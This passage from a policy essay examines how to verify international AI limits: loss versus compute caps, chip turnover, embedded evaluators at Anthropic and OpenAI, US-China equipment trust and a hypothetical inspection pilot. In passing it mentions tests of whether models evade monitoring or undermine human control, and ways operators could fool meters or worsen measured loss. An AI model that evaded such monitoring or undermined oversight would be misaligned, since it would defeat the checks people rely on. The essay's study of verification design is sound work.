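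The measure has an advantage over counting operations, because better algorithms lower a model's loss even if the amount of computing stays the same. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an employee of the evaluator METR who considered it much better than compute alone for this reason.

On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, supported limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved. But in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

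Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's own loss figures and welcomed work on shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Another Chinese report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), describes them.

Loss depends only on pretraining, so it doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on the capability index that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than OpenAI's o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. GPT-4o and o3 also have about the same loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of their 22-point difference in score to reinforcement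 learning.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily cheat by changing how they train a model so that its loss gets worse while its abilities stay the same. The third is that a limit on pretraining would lead companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in ways nobody intended. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

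Pachocki anticipated part of this. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that he listed four difficulties: comparing companies, connecting the number to practical safety tests, accounting for progress outside pretraining, and not knowing how low loss can go.

The way companies' models are compared can favor one company over another. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. A model that splits the passage into 100 tokens has a loss of 1.2 per token, and one that splits it into 150 has a loss of 0.8. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a careless comparison would put Anthropic much closer to any limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this particular distortion. But if companies had already agreed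 to a limit on loss per token, the company that gained from the mistake would have had a reason to defend it.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress a limit on loss would miss, using 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress, with a plausible range from 35% to 75% of the normal speed. Ivanov doubts that the result would carry over neatly if companies had a strong reason to find other routes to progress.

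The 22-point change from GPT-4o to o3 is another reason for doubt. If the two indexes are on about the same scale, that is more than three years of progress at Ivanov's rate, but OpenAI released the models 11 months apart. Ivanov's sample starts after reasoning models had appeared, so it provides little evidence about the next invention of that kind.

OpenAI's history shows how a measure can lose its value and regain it. Mowshowitz observes that in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, pretraining scores hardly changed and nearly all of the company's progress came from later training and reasoning. A limit set at GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have looked sensible but restricted very little until late 2025. Pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3, so the same kind of limit would now have a much larger effect.

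Larsen and colleagues support a limit on loss anyway, though they prefer other ways of slowing AI. They think companies and auditors could amend a first standard as problems appeared. Their extreme example of cheating is a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur. Auditors would notice that, but they would need to read training code and data to catch subtler tricks.

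Larsen and colleagues worry more about stored progress. If a cap applies only to finished models, researchers will keep finding better methods they can't yet use. When someone relaxes or breaks the limit, those methods could produce a sudden jump in capabilities, and a thief could use them in the meantime. For this reason, they would also limit work on pretraining methods, which would require far more intrusive monitoring than a test on a sample of text.

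The two companies disagree less than their argument suggests. Pachocki wanted other measurements alongside perplexity, and Kaplan would keep loss and add three measures: the overall ability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. But each measure requires a different kind of access.

| Measure | What a verifier would need | What it can miss |
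|---|---|---|
| Training operations | Chip counts, power readings and records of work | Better algorithms, and reasoning after training |
| Loss | The pretrained model and text that it has not seen | Reinforcement learning, and deliberately worsened scores |
| Ability of finished models | The finished model and secret tests | Abilities that the tests do not cover or the model conceals |
| AI's contribution to AI research | Internal records and interviews | Work that a company describes as something else |

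The power meters and network taps in today's pilots mostly suit the first row. If they are the only tools ready when talks begin, diplomats will be tempted to limit training operations because monitors can count them, much as the 1963 treaty covered the tests that were easy to detect. A limit on loss would be harder to arrange between rival states, because a verifier would have to run the other side's pretrained model, one of a developer's most valuable secrets. A neutral data centre could run the model instead, so anyone who thinks loss is the better measure has a reason to develop such centres now.

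### How quickly AI hardware turns over

Equipment lock-in should be weaker for AI than for the test ban because the stock of chips is growing fast. If installed computing power grows by a factor *g* each year and owners retire nothing, today's equipment will make up *g*^(−*t*) of the total after *t* years. At *g* = 2.5, its share after two years is 1/2.5², or 16%. Estimates of *g* for the years up to 2025 range from roughly 2.3 to 3.3.

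| Growth per year | Old share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 times | 43% | 19% | 8% |
| 2.5 times | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| 3.3 times | 30% | 9% | 3% |

If every new chip had a better security feature from January 2027, and the world's AI computing power grew 2.5-fold each year, chips with that feature would provide 84% of that power by January 2029. A bad design would also fade quickly once manufacturers replaced it. The change would happen even faster if owners scrapped old chips.

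The percentage can be misleading because the old chips remain as new ones are added. For a treaty meant to prevent one dangerous training run, the number of unmonitored chips matters more than their share. Two years later, with algorithms improving threefold a year, a million chips without the feature could train what would have taken nine million at the start.

Growth might also slow, possibly because of a treaty. If an agreement cut growth to 20% a year, today's equipment would still make up 69% of the total after two years. Negotiators who restrict chip production therefore need to settle what goes into the chips beforehand, or require owners to replace old ones.

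### Ways to keep the choices open

Waiting for perfect terms is also risky. Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody yet knows what "pacing" AI would mean in practice, and that policymakers will later grab a flawed mechanism unless people work out mechanisms now. A threshold officials choose in a hurry after an accident could be as hard to change as one engineers chose too early.

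Devices outside the chips are the simplest way to avoid equipment lock-in. Technicians can replace a power meter or a network tap without waiting for a new generation of processors, and can also fit one to old chips. But an operator may find it easier to tamper with a separate box than with a circuit inside the chip, so external devices need seals, cameras and visits.

Replaceable software lets engineers correct a bad measure without changing the hardware, as the test-ban network has done with its data processing. But between rivals, whoever writes an update could make the system reveal more than the parties agreed to, or fail to detect cheating. Both sides would therefore have to examine each new version and keep using the old one until both approved. This would be slow, but much quicker than amending a treaty.

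Drafters can put a limit's purpose in the treaty and its numerical value in an annex that is easier to amend. Scher and colleagues would also require only a few governments to agree to a change, starting with the United States and China. This makes the limits adaptable, but other members would be accepting thresholds that two governments could change.

A formula could make the adjustment automatic. To keep permitted runs equally capable, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to about 10²³ after two years if algorithms improve threefold a year, and to 10²² if they improve tenfold, which the Institute for Progress thinks possible. Because these limits differ by a factor of 11, the parties would still need to agree on who measures the improvement and how. They should do that before either side knows which answer it will want. In 1958 the experts agreed on a threshold without agreeing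 on what would happen if new tests contradicted it, and when the data came, each side treated the revision as a political move.

Reviews should have fixed calendar dates, since a review that waits for entry into force may never happen. Each review also needs a rule for what happens to the old limit if the parties can't agree on a new one. If the old limit lapses, a government that dislikes it can end it by refusing every replacement. If it stays in force unchanged, nobody has to update it, and better algorithms slowly make it meaningless. A reasonable compromise is to keep the old limit in force but have a joint technical panel publish, every year, how capable a model can now be without exceeding it.

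## Who should build AI verification before any agreement exists?

Whoever builds the first AI verification tools will make many of the choices that become hard to change later, including what the tools measure and who may examine them. No existing body has everything the job requires: the trust of rival states, access to current AI hardware, money, technical skill, and the ability to survive changes of government, since the work could outlast a president's term.

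The ratings in this table are rough judgements. Nobody has set up the last three bodies in the form verification would require, so those rows are partly guesses.

| Possible builder | Trust from rivals | Current hardware | Money | Technical skill | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies | Very low | Moderate | Plenty | Strong in surveillance and attack | Strong |
| National AI institutes | Low to moderate | Depends on companies | Modest | Good | Uncertain |
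| Chipmakers and AI companies | Low | Best | Plenty | Best | Strong while it suits the business |
| Nonprofit and start-up laboratories | Moderate | Poor | Little | Good, but few people | Depends on donors and customers |
| Joint US-China research programme | High between the two | Limited by export controls | Uncertain | Good | Weak |
| Standing multilateral expert group | Fairly high | Members' own | Little | Good | Fairly strong |
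| New international organisation | Potentially high | By negotiation | Steady if members pay | Must recruit | Strong once established |

### Intelligence agencies and national institutes

Intelligence agencies could start immediately, without anyone's permission. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the Institute for Progress (IFP), Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) propose that American agencies search for foreign chips using informants, intercepted messages, satellite and infrared images, and records of the chip supply. They compare this to how the agencies track nuclear material to help international inspectors.

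Intelligence agencies are the wrong bodies to design equipment for a rival's buildings. Neither China nor the United States would install a meter from the other's intelligence agencies, such as the US National Security Agency or China's Ministry of State Security.

National AI institutes look less threatening. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department and tests AI models. IFP proposes giving it 184 staff and at least $84 million a year, but money alone would not give it access to AI models. Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* points out that the government's testers rely on models that companies volunteer up to 30 days before release.

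The institute also shows how a change of government can redirect such a body. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, but the Trump administration had renamed it by June 2025. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* reports that the international coalition of such institutes had also dropped "safety" from its name by December 2025. The American institute kept working, but a foreign partner would have had to ask whether its priorities had changed.

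China has no single equivalent. Researchers from Tsinghua University and two other Chinese institutions launched a network for AI development and safety research in February 2025. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) write that China has increasingly treated AI as an engine of economic growth since January 2025. The institutes in both countries therefore answer to governments that want AI to advance quickly, which may limit how much they can spend on tools for slowing it.

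Institutes in smaller countries could be useful intermediaries. Milton wants Britain's institute to join existing verification projects before starting its own. IFP suggests that the ten members of an international network of institutes, including the United States, Britain, Kenya and Singapore, work with non-members such as China on verification techniques.

### The plan for a verification consortium

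IFP's main proposal is an AI Verification Consortium that CAISI and industry would lead together. Its members would come from companies, government and philanthropy. They would decide what an agreement might need to verify and by when, give grants to engineers, and advise American diplomats on what is possible.

Philanthropists could run the consortium without the government, but IFP gives three reasons to involve it. Competing companies may not cooperate closely unless the government brings them together. Officials also know more about which checks a treaty would need, and their participation would make the technology look more credible.

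| Part of the plan | What it would produce | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware testbeds | Machines that engineers can modify, tamper with and break | AI and cloud companies, mostly by providing equipment |
| Small prizes | Solutions to well-defined problems | Philanthropists, possibly with federal money |
| Adversarial contest | Monitoring systems that other teams have tried to cheat | Companies provide hardware; philanthropists may fund the rest |
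| Verifiable data centre | A complete design, and evidence of what it costs to run | Industry and nonprofit partners, in shares not yet settled |
| Federal research programmes | Prototypes and basic science | The Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation |

The testbeds help because few small laboratories can afford to damage an advanced AI server while testing a tap. One server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a full rack more than $3 million. IFP thinks an ideal cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions.

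Small prizes suit problems whose solution a judge can easily recognise. One candidate is identifying a chip's work from its power use and temperature, even when the operator tries to disguise it. Another is speeding up zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a particular model produced an output without revealing the model. These proofs are still far too slow for frontier AI. An earlier industry-funded competition, ZPrize, paid out more than $4 million for faster proofs. Average gains ranged from 2.3 to 11.3 times, and one category reached 150 times. Entrants had to publish their code, which would be a good rule for verification prizes because foreign engineers could then examine the results.

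The most original part is the adversarial contest, in which companies, national institutes or other teams would submit monitoring systems. Judges would review the designs on paper for weaknesses, then choose finalists. Each finalist would get a cluster drawing less than a megawatt, enough for perhaps 700 chips if each needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. The teams would then make mock agreements, such as a promise to run finished models and do no training. They could win prizes by breaking an agreement without being caught, or by proving that another team had broken one.

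This contest would be a far harder test than a developer attacking its own monitor, and far larger than Lucid Computing's planned trial on 16 chips. It would still make the technology look more secure than it is. IFP concedes that contestants could not match the best state attackers, and a contest would probably not reveal that someone could blackmail a technician. The judges' review on paper is meant to catch some weaknesses of that kind.

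The verifiable data centre would show whether the parts work together at an acceptable cost. IFP would have intelligence agencies try to defeat it. IFP also wants it kept separate from a proposed high-security data centre for storing valuable AI models, because devices that let a rival monitor a building can also give attackers and disloyal staff more ways in.

For the federal programmes, IFP cites Project Vela, which it links to the 1963 treaty on nuclear testing. Vela began four years before the treaty, so it is an even better precedent for early research than IFP suggests.

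The consortium would do well on hardware, skill and probably money. Its mixture of funders would also protect it somewhat from restrictions by Congress, which has limited what American money for the test-ban network can pay for. Trust is its main weakness. IFP admits that US involvement might lower foreign confidence. It would like other governments to take part, or at least be able to see the work, but it puts speed first.

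That is reasonable for research that anyone can repeat. If engineers publish a method for recognising training from power readings, a laboratory in Beijing can test it on its own machines. It is much less reasonable for finished equipment, especially since IFP also wants CAISI to advise on export controls, which means Chinese officials would be examining devices from a body that helps decide what China may not buy.

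### Companies that invite inspectors

AI companies and chipmakers have the newest chips and the people who understand them best, but they would be designing checks on themselves. The United Nations brief on verifying frontier AI concludes that outside checks are still needed even when companies report on themselves. Since September 2026, two leading companies have given some outsiders access.

That month, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In October, Anthropic announced the first such team, from the nonprofit METR, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot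 veto their reports but can require them to remove some sensitive information, as Boero explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

Anthropic's power to redact greatly limited the evidence METR could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster.

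METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing, but they still cannot check the conclusions. This is more serious because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. People who already trust METR may accept its judgement, but a Chinese official has no reason to. Anthropic's reason for withholding the evidence has some merit, since the details that would best show how fast a company is advancing could also help its rivals catch up.

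Terms have varied even for the same evaluator. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions apart from exceptions noted in the text. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published account.

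OpenAI then brought in four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, and named them on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own safety training or human control. Apollo can publicly explain the limits it worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

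In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said this was far less than the "employee-like access" Sam Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, which would discourage whistleblowers.

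OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards for such visits exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) fairly judges that the arrangement is welcome because OpenAI entered it voluntarily, but that it does not meet Altman's pledge.

Payment is another problem. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too small, is too close to the company socially, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take back. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI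 companies.

Gyges wrote a month before the team moved in, but the point about authority still applies. A bank cannot send its supervisors home when it dislikes their findings. Both AI companies have joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but the pledge does not give them legal powers. The companies offer voluntary transparency on their own terms. Evaluators can use it to learn how to work inside a secretive company, and what access to demand if a law or treaty ever gives them the right to enter.

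### What small laboratories can do

Nonprofits and start-ups can make progress without owning much hardware. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how a nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), tested Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI wanted to keep its safety questions secret, and Google wanted to protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. After both sides approved the software, the encrypted questions and weights went into a protected area of Google's computers, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. Singapore's national institute ran a separate evaluation with its own private questions.

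This is close to what a treaty would need for testing models, but Google supplied the machines. A rival government would ask who had built the protected area and whether it had a hidden way in. The test also involved willing partners and a fairly small model.

The smaller groups' greatest advantage may be that they can publish nearly everything. Amodo and Lucid Computing are building two of the first hardware pilots, and two nonprofits organised *AViD Workshop 2026*, the May meeting of verification researchers. China won't automatically see any of them as neutral, since most of the field is American or British, but a rival can check a small group's published circuit diagram more easily than a company's claim about a secret chip. These groups need steady funding, and they need access to chips, which IFP's testbeds would help with.

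### Research with China

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) considers whether joint safety research might advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opening to do harm. It finds that verification may be one of the more suitable areas for cooperation. That makes sense, because a better power meter doesn't make anyone's AI more capable. The risk is that researchers will discover attacks along the way, such as a method for fooling a meter, that would also help anyone trying to cheat.

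In a November 2026 paper, Shih and colleagues, who include American and Chinese authors, discuss how to turn broad goals for AI into specific claims that someone can check. They sort the methods into those based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and consider what would make research on verification tools trustworthy to both countries. The paper shows that scholars from the two countries can agree on a framework. Agreeing to open a joint laboratory would be much harder, because governments would have to approve the people and the equipment.

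Some Chinese scholars want such tools. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a Tsinghua University centre, Dong argues for safety tests that third parties can repeat and records that reveal any tampering. Dong writes that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without exposing a model's weights or data.

Officials are likely to move more slowly. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* reports a survey in which experts rated twelve topics for talks between the US and Chinese governments. The specialists in US-China relations among them gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. Both are much less intrusive than inspecting data centres.

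The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes progress separately, because a strong, binding agreement is probably out of reach for now. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also want the official talks to remain a modest exchange of technical practices and to exclude export controls. Their advice would keep the talks going, but someone else would have to build the shared tools.

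Parallel work could still produce results that both sides trust. An American and a Chinese laboratory could buy the same equipment, run the same experiments and compare their findings. Neither would need to admit the other's staff, and one could continue if the other closed. Both could start with NVIDIA's H200, the chip that researchers used in two of the main power-metering experiments, although the results might not apply to newer chips. IFP reports that the United States has approved sales of the H200 to China.

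### Making one side's equipment acceptable to the other

Suppose American engineers design a power meter for use in a Chinese data centre. The Chinese operator worries that it contains a transmitter. If Chinese engineers supply the meter instead, the Americans worry that it reports false readings.

Publishing the design helps with both fears. A power meter has so few parts that each side's experts can understand all of them, which nobody can do with an advanced processor. Each side can also build its own version from the same plans. But publishing the design doesn't show that the installed device matches it.

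Random selection can check that. Say the supplier delivers 20 identical meters. The other side picks 10 at random, takes them home and dismantles them, and both sides then install the remaining 10. If the supplier has altered 5 of the 20, the chance that all 5 escape inspection is

C(15,10) / C(20,10) = 3,003 / 184,756 ≈ 1.6%

so the inspectors have about a 98% chance of finding at least one, provided that they recognise the alteration when they see it. If the supplier has altered only one meter, their chance falls to 50%. To raise it to 95%, they would have to dismantle 19 of the 20.

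The method therefore protects better against false readings than against spying, because an operator hiding a large training run would have to rig many meters, while a spy might need only one transmitter. The operator has to rely on shielding, guards and a ban on outside connections to protect against a single transmitter. Random selection suits cheap devices best, because the dismantled ones are lost. But nobody expects the dismantled meters back, so it avoids the Trilateral Initiative's difficulty over returning examined equipment.

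Neither method catches a flaw in the shared design, which every copy would have. Joint testing might catch one if each side attacks the meter and also tries it on known workloads. But a government that finds a weakness may keep quiet about it to use it later. Prizes for reporting flaws would tempt independent researchers, though probably not intelligence agencies. Several meters designed by different teams would be safer than one, since a secret weakness in one might not exist in the others.

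The LessWrong post *If you can't trust then verify* argues that a processor both rivals trust probably isn't feasible, but that they could agree on physical inspection. The design in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* follows the same reasoning. Equipment can therefore become acceptable to a rival if it is simple, cheap and outside the chip. The most advanced processors will probably never meet that standard.

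### An expert group or a new organisation

A standing group of experts from many countries could compare the results of such tests. The nearest existing body, which has its secretariat at Britain's AI Security Institute, produces the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report reviews research for governments, but its experts do not test equipment. A verification group would need laboratories that run agreed trials on their own machines and report in a common format, much as the Group of Scientific Experts did with seismic stations.

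Such a group would be cheap and politically easy to join, because members wouldn't have to promise to limit anything. That would also help it survive elections. But it would be slow, because it would decide by consensus. The seismologists needed eight years to reach their first full test, and AI chips would go through several generations in that time. The group could reduce the delay by letting any two members start a trial and asking the rest only to review the results.

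A new international organisation could do more, such as employing staff from rival countries, storing sealed reference devices and running the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose. But governments would have to agree on its location, budget and voting rules before they had agreed on what it should check. Unlike the test-ban Commission, it would have no signed treaty to work from, and its members could spend years arguing about the limits they had put off negotiating. Founding one makes more sense once negotiators have at least a draft agreement.

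### One builder or several?

A single builder could make the parts fit together and would be clearly responsible if they did not. One weak part can make the whole verification system fail. For example, a perfect method for rerunning AI work is useless if nobody has worked out how to install the network taps. When several bodies share the work, each may assume another is handling the dull parts.

But the qualities that a builder needs conflict. The bodies with the best hardware are the ones that rivals trust least, and a body that rivals might trust would take years to set up. It is better to give each job to the builder that suits it:

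- Intelligence agencies look for undeclared data centres.
- AI companies and chipmakers supply current hardware and let engineers install devices in working data centres.
- Nonprofit and start-up laboratories design meters and taps, and publish the plans.
- National institutes write the tests and pay separate teams to attack the equipment.
- Chinese and American researchers repeat the same tests in their own laboratories, and an expert group compares the results.

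The consortium could coordinate the American share, with two changes to IFP's plan. It should publish its designs from the start and invite foreign laboratories to reproduce them, even before their governments agree to anything. This would add little delay, whereas asking other governments to approve each step could add a lot. Intelligence agencies should also stay out of the consortium's design work. They could still attack finished copies in their own laboratories, as Chinese agencies certainly would, but their engineers would have had no chance to hide anything in the design.

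The people who fund the building of a verification system should not also fund the attacks that test it. A company that has donated a cluster and hopes to sell the finished system has little reason to pay someone to try to break it. National institutes could fund the attackers directly, and philanthropists could take over if a new government cut the budget. This arrangement would not need a legislature's approval first and would cost far less than a data centre.

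## Would an early AI system follow the test-ban pattern?

The test-ban network became a working monitoring system even though its treaty has not entered into force. An AI monitoring system built before any limits are agreed would be more likely to become a lasting exchange of information or an open-ended research programme. Nobody has run such a system between rival states, so these are inferences from five differences between nuclear testing and AI development.

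| Feature | Nuclear testing in 1996 | AI development in late 2026 | What becomes likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the evidence | Waves and gases cross borders | Mostly inside private data centres | Substitution |
| Existing restraint | All five recognised nuclear powers had stopped | No shared limit | Substitution, at the expense of momentum |
| The forbidden act | Any nuclear explosion | Disputed | Entrenchment |
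| States whose consent matters | 44 | Chiefly two | Momentum |
| Pace of change | Decades | Months | Entrenchment of a research programme, not of a working network |

### Five differences

A country that tests a nuclear weapon cannot stop the waves from the explosion from spreading. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reports that the test-ban network has had no known major failures. For AI, satellites can spot a data centre with more than 10,000 H100-class chips, as Scher and colleagues note. Satellites can't show what the chips are computing, so a government that wants to know needs permission to enter, and it will normally have to open one of its own sites in return.

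This gives AI monitoring data more bargaining value than seismic data. India could stay out of the test ban and still use other people's seismometers, but a country outside an AI arrangement would learn very little. The same feature also favours substitution. Each government would have to expose some of its own secrets to get information, and would then see a limit on its AI as a further sacrifice that brought little extra knowledge. Data centre owners would probably welcome an end to inspections, and civil users would do less to entrench the system because its few confidential results would be no use to tsunami centres or whale researchers.

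The second difference is that the five recognised nuclear powers had already stopped testing when the test ban opened for signature, so joining mostly meant not starting again. Governments have no comparable moratorium on AI. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes the new US-China dialogue as a way to exchange views, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that the two countries will speed up work on military crisis communications. IFP points out that American and Chinese companies both signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024. Those were voluntary promises about managing risk and did not cap anyone's training.

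An AI limit would therefore require both governments to give up something they now spend heavily on. That makes momentum toward a limit less likely, and information the easiest thing to agree on. It also makes monitoring a poorer substitute for a limit than it was in nuclear testing. States that signed the test ban without ratifying it got both the data and a world with very few tests. An AI monitoring system without limits would supply only the data, so a government that feared AI itself would still have a reason to seek limits.

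*An international AI slowdown is ready whenever politicians*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a joint slowdown is already technically possible, and that China would have strong incentives to agree if the United States slowed its own AI development and offered a reciprocal audit. Restraint would come before an agreement, as in the early 1990s, when countries paused nuclear testing before treaty talks began. But those countries had already carried out many tests and could keep their weapons. Moving first on AI is much riskier because a country that slows its development might lose its lead.

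Test-ban negotiators broadly agreed on what a nuclear test was, though they argued about tiny releases of energy. There is no such agreement about AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found proposed training thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a factor of 10,000. This lack of agreement also affects engineers, because some tools can check only one claim. Amodo therefore asks governments and companies to say which claims they most need to check.

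This uncertainty favours entrenchment, because until governments decide what to forbid, researchers can always find another claim worth studying. Some momentum is also possible, because diplomats could learn from a pilot which limits inspectors can check.

The small number of important states favors momentum more than any other factor. Suppose each required state has a 90% chance of ratifying, independently of the others. A treaty that requires 44 states then has a 0.9⁴⁴, or about 1%, chance that all of them ratify, while a treaty that requires two has an 81% chance. In practice, governments influence one another's decisions, and 90% is far too high for an AI treaty today, but requiring fewer states clearly helps.

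A US-China system may be less likely to become entrenched. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties used their own inspectors 95% of the time. A US-China system would therefore probably have no large secretariat with its own reasons to continue, and no officials like those at the test-ban Commission, who travel the world asking governments to ratify.

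Two countries may not be enough, however. According to IFP, the White House has said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a cloud service to train its Kimi K3 model on NVIDIA chips in Thailand. Countries that host data centres for others would have to take part, even if they trained no advanced models themselves.

The last difference is that AI changes quickly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that the chemical weapons treaty's inspection rules from 1997 still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. A seismometer installed in 2000 can still detect explosions, but a method for recognising training on one chip might fail on the next generation. Governments would have to redesign an AI verification system every few years to keep it useful. They could end the system at each redesign. But engineers would also have a sensible reason to ask for another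 round of trials, so a research programme could last longer than any particular set of working monitors.

### A two-year pilot

In a hypothetical arrangement, the United States and China each open one data centre to the other for two years. Each building has 10,000 chips that run finished models for customers. Each country needs to check that nobody uses the other's chips for training. An operator's word is not enough because, as MIRI notes, most chips that can run AI can also train it. Neither government accepts any limit outside the two buildings.

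Inspectors count the chips and install power meters and network taps that both sides have examined. Every month they choose 300 pieces of recorded work at random, and a sealed facility reruns them. Daley would also require "filterability", meaning the inspected side can confirm what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed.

Inspectors would make 7,200 checks at each site over the two years. If honest work fails one check in 1,000, about seven of those checks would fail by accident. Seven failures would put the true failure rate between roughly 0.04% and 0.2%, with 95% confidence. That range is precise enough to help negotiators write a procedure for failed checks, which they could not do responsibly from laboratory results alone.

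The pilot would not reveal undeclared data centres. Each government would also choose a building it could safely show, so neither would learn much about the other's most advanced work. Inspecting one site each would probably reveal too little to replace an agreement, though a larger pilot might reveal enough.

In the version that leads to agreement, a check fails in the fourth month. The two teams trace it to a software fault within three weeks and write down how they did it. After a year they publish their error rates together. Then something outside the pilot, such as a serious accident or a change of leader, makes both governments want a limit. Their negotiators reuse the pilot's procedure for failed checks, and the governments accept a modest binding duty, such as a cap on training runs at all declared sites. The evidence for this version would be a government that stops objecting that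 a limit is impossible to check and accepts a duty that changes what it builds. Praise for the pilot would not count, and a draft text would be only weak evidence.

The pilot could also succeed and leave both governments content with information alone. They would expand monitoring from one site each to ten and begin notifying each other before large training runs. Daley calls this "reciprocal warning". Both countries would keep developing AI with less fear of a surprise. He considers it most plausible when neither side can be sure that a lead will last, since a country that expected to gain a decisive advantage would not want to warn its rival. The signs of this outcome would be that the number of monitored sites grows while no limit is being negotiated, and that officials cite the monitoring as a reason a limit can wait.

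Whether that would be a bad result depends on which danger matters most. If the two countries are racing mainly because each fears the other is secretly ahead, reliable warning could calm them considerably. It would do much less to reduce the risk that a declared, fully visible training run produces a system nobody can control. The warning may also come too late. Daley points out that a monitoring system that detects a run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

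Endless renewal would attract less attention. For example, in month 20 the technical team might report good progress and several open questions. Both operators are about to replace their chips, so the governments extend the pilot for two years to find out whether the results apply to the new ones. In month 44 they extend it for another two years. No government rejects a limit, because nobody asks them to decide on one. The renewal documents would show this pattern if they set a new end date and listed new experiments but kept the same sites and duties and named no decision that the results would inform.

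The pilot could also collapse after a failed check or over an unrelated dispute, such as one about Taiwan. If it began in 2027 with politics much as they are now, agreement would probably be the least likely outcome. The two governments' choice between expanding the pilot and renewing it would depend largely on whether they valued warning enough to reveal more of their secrets.

### Rules against a permanent provisional state

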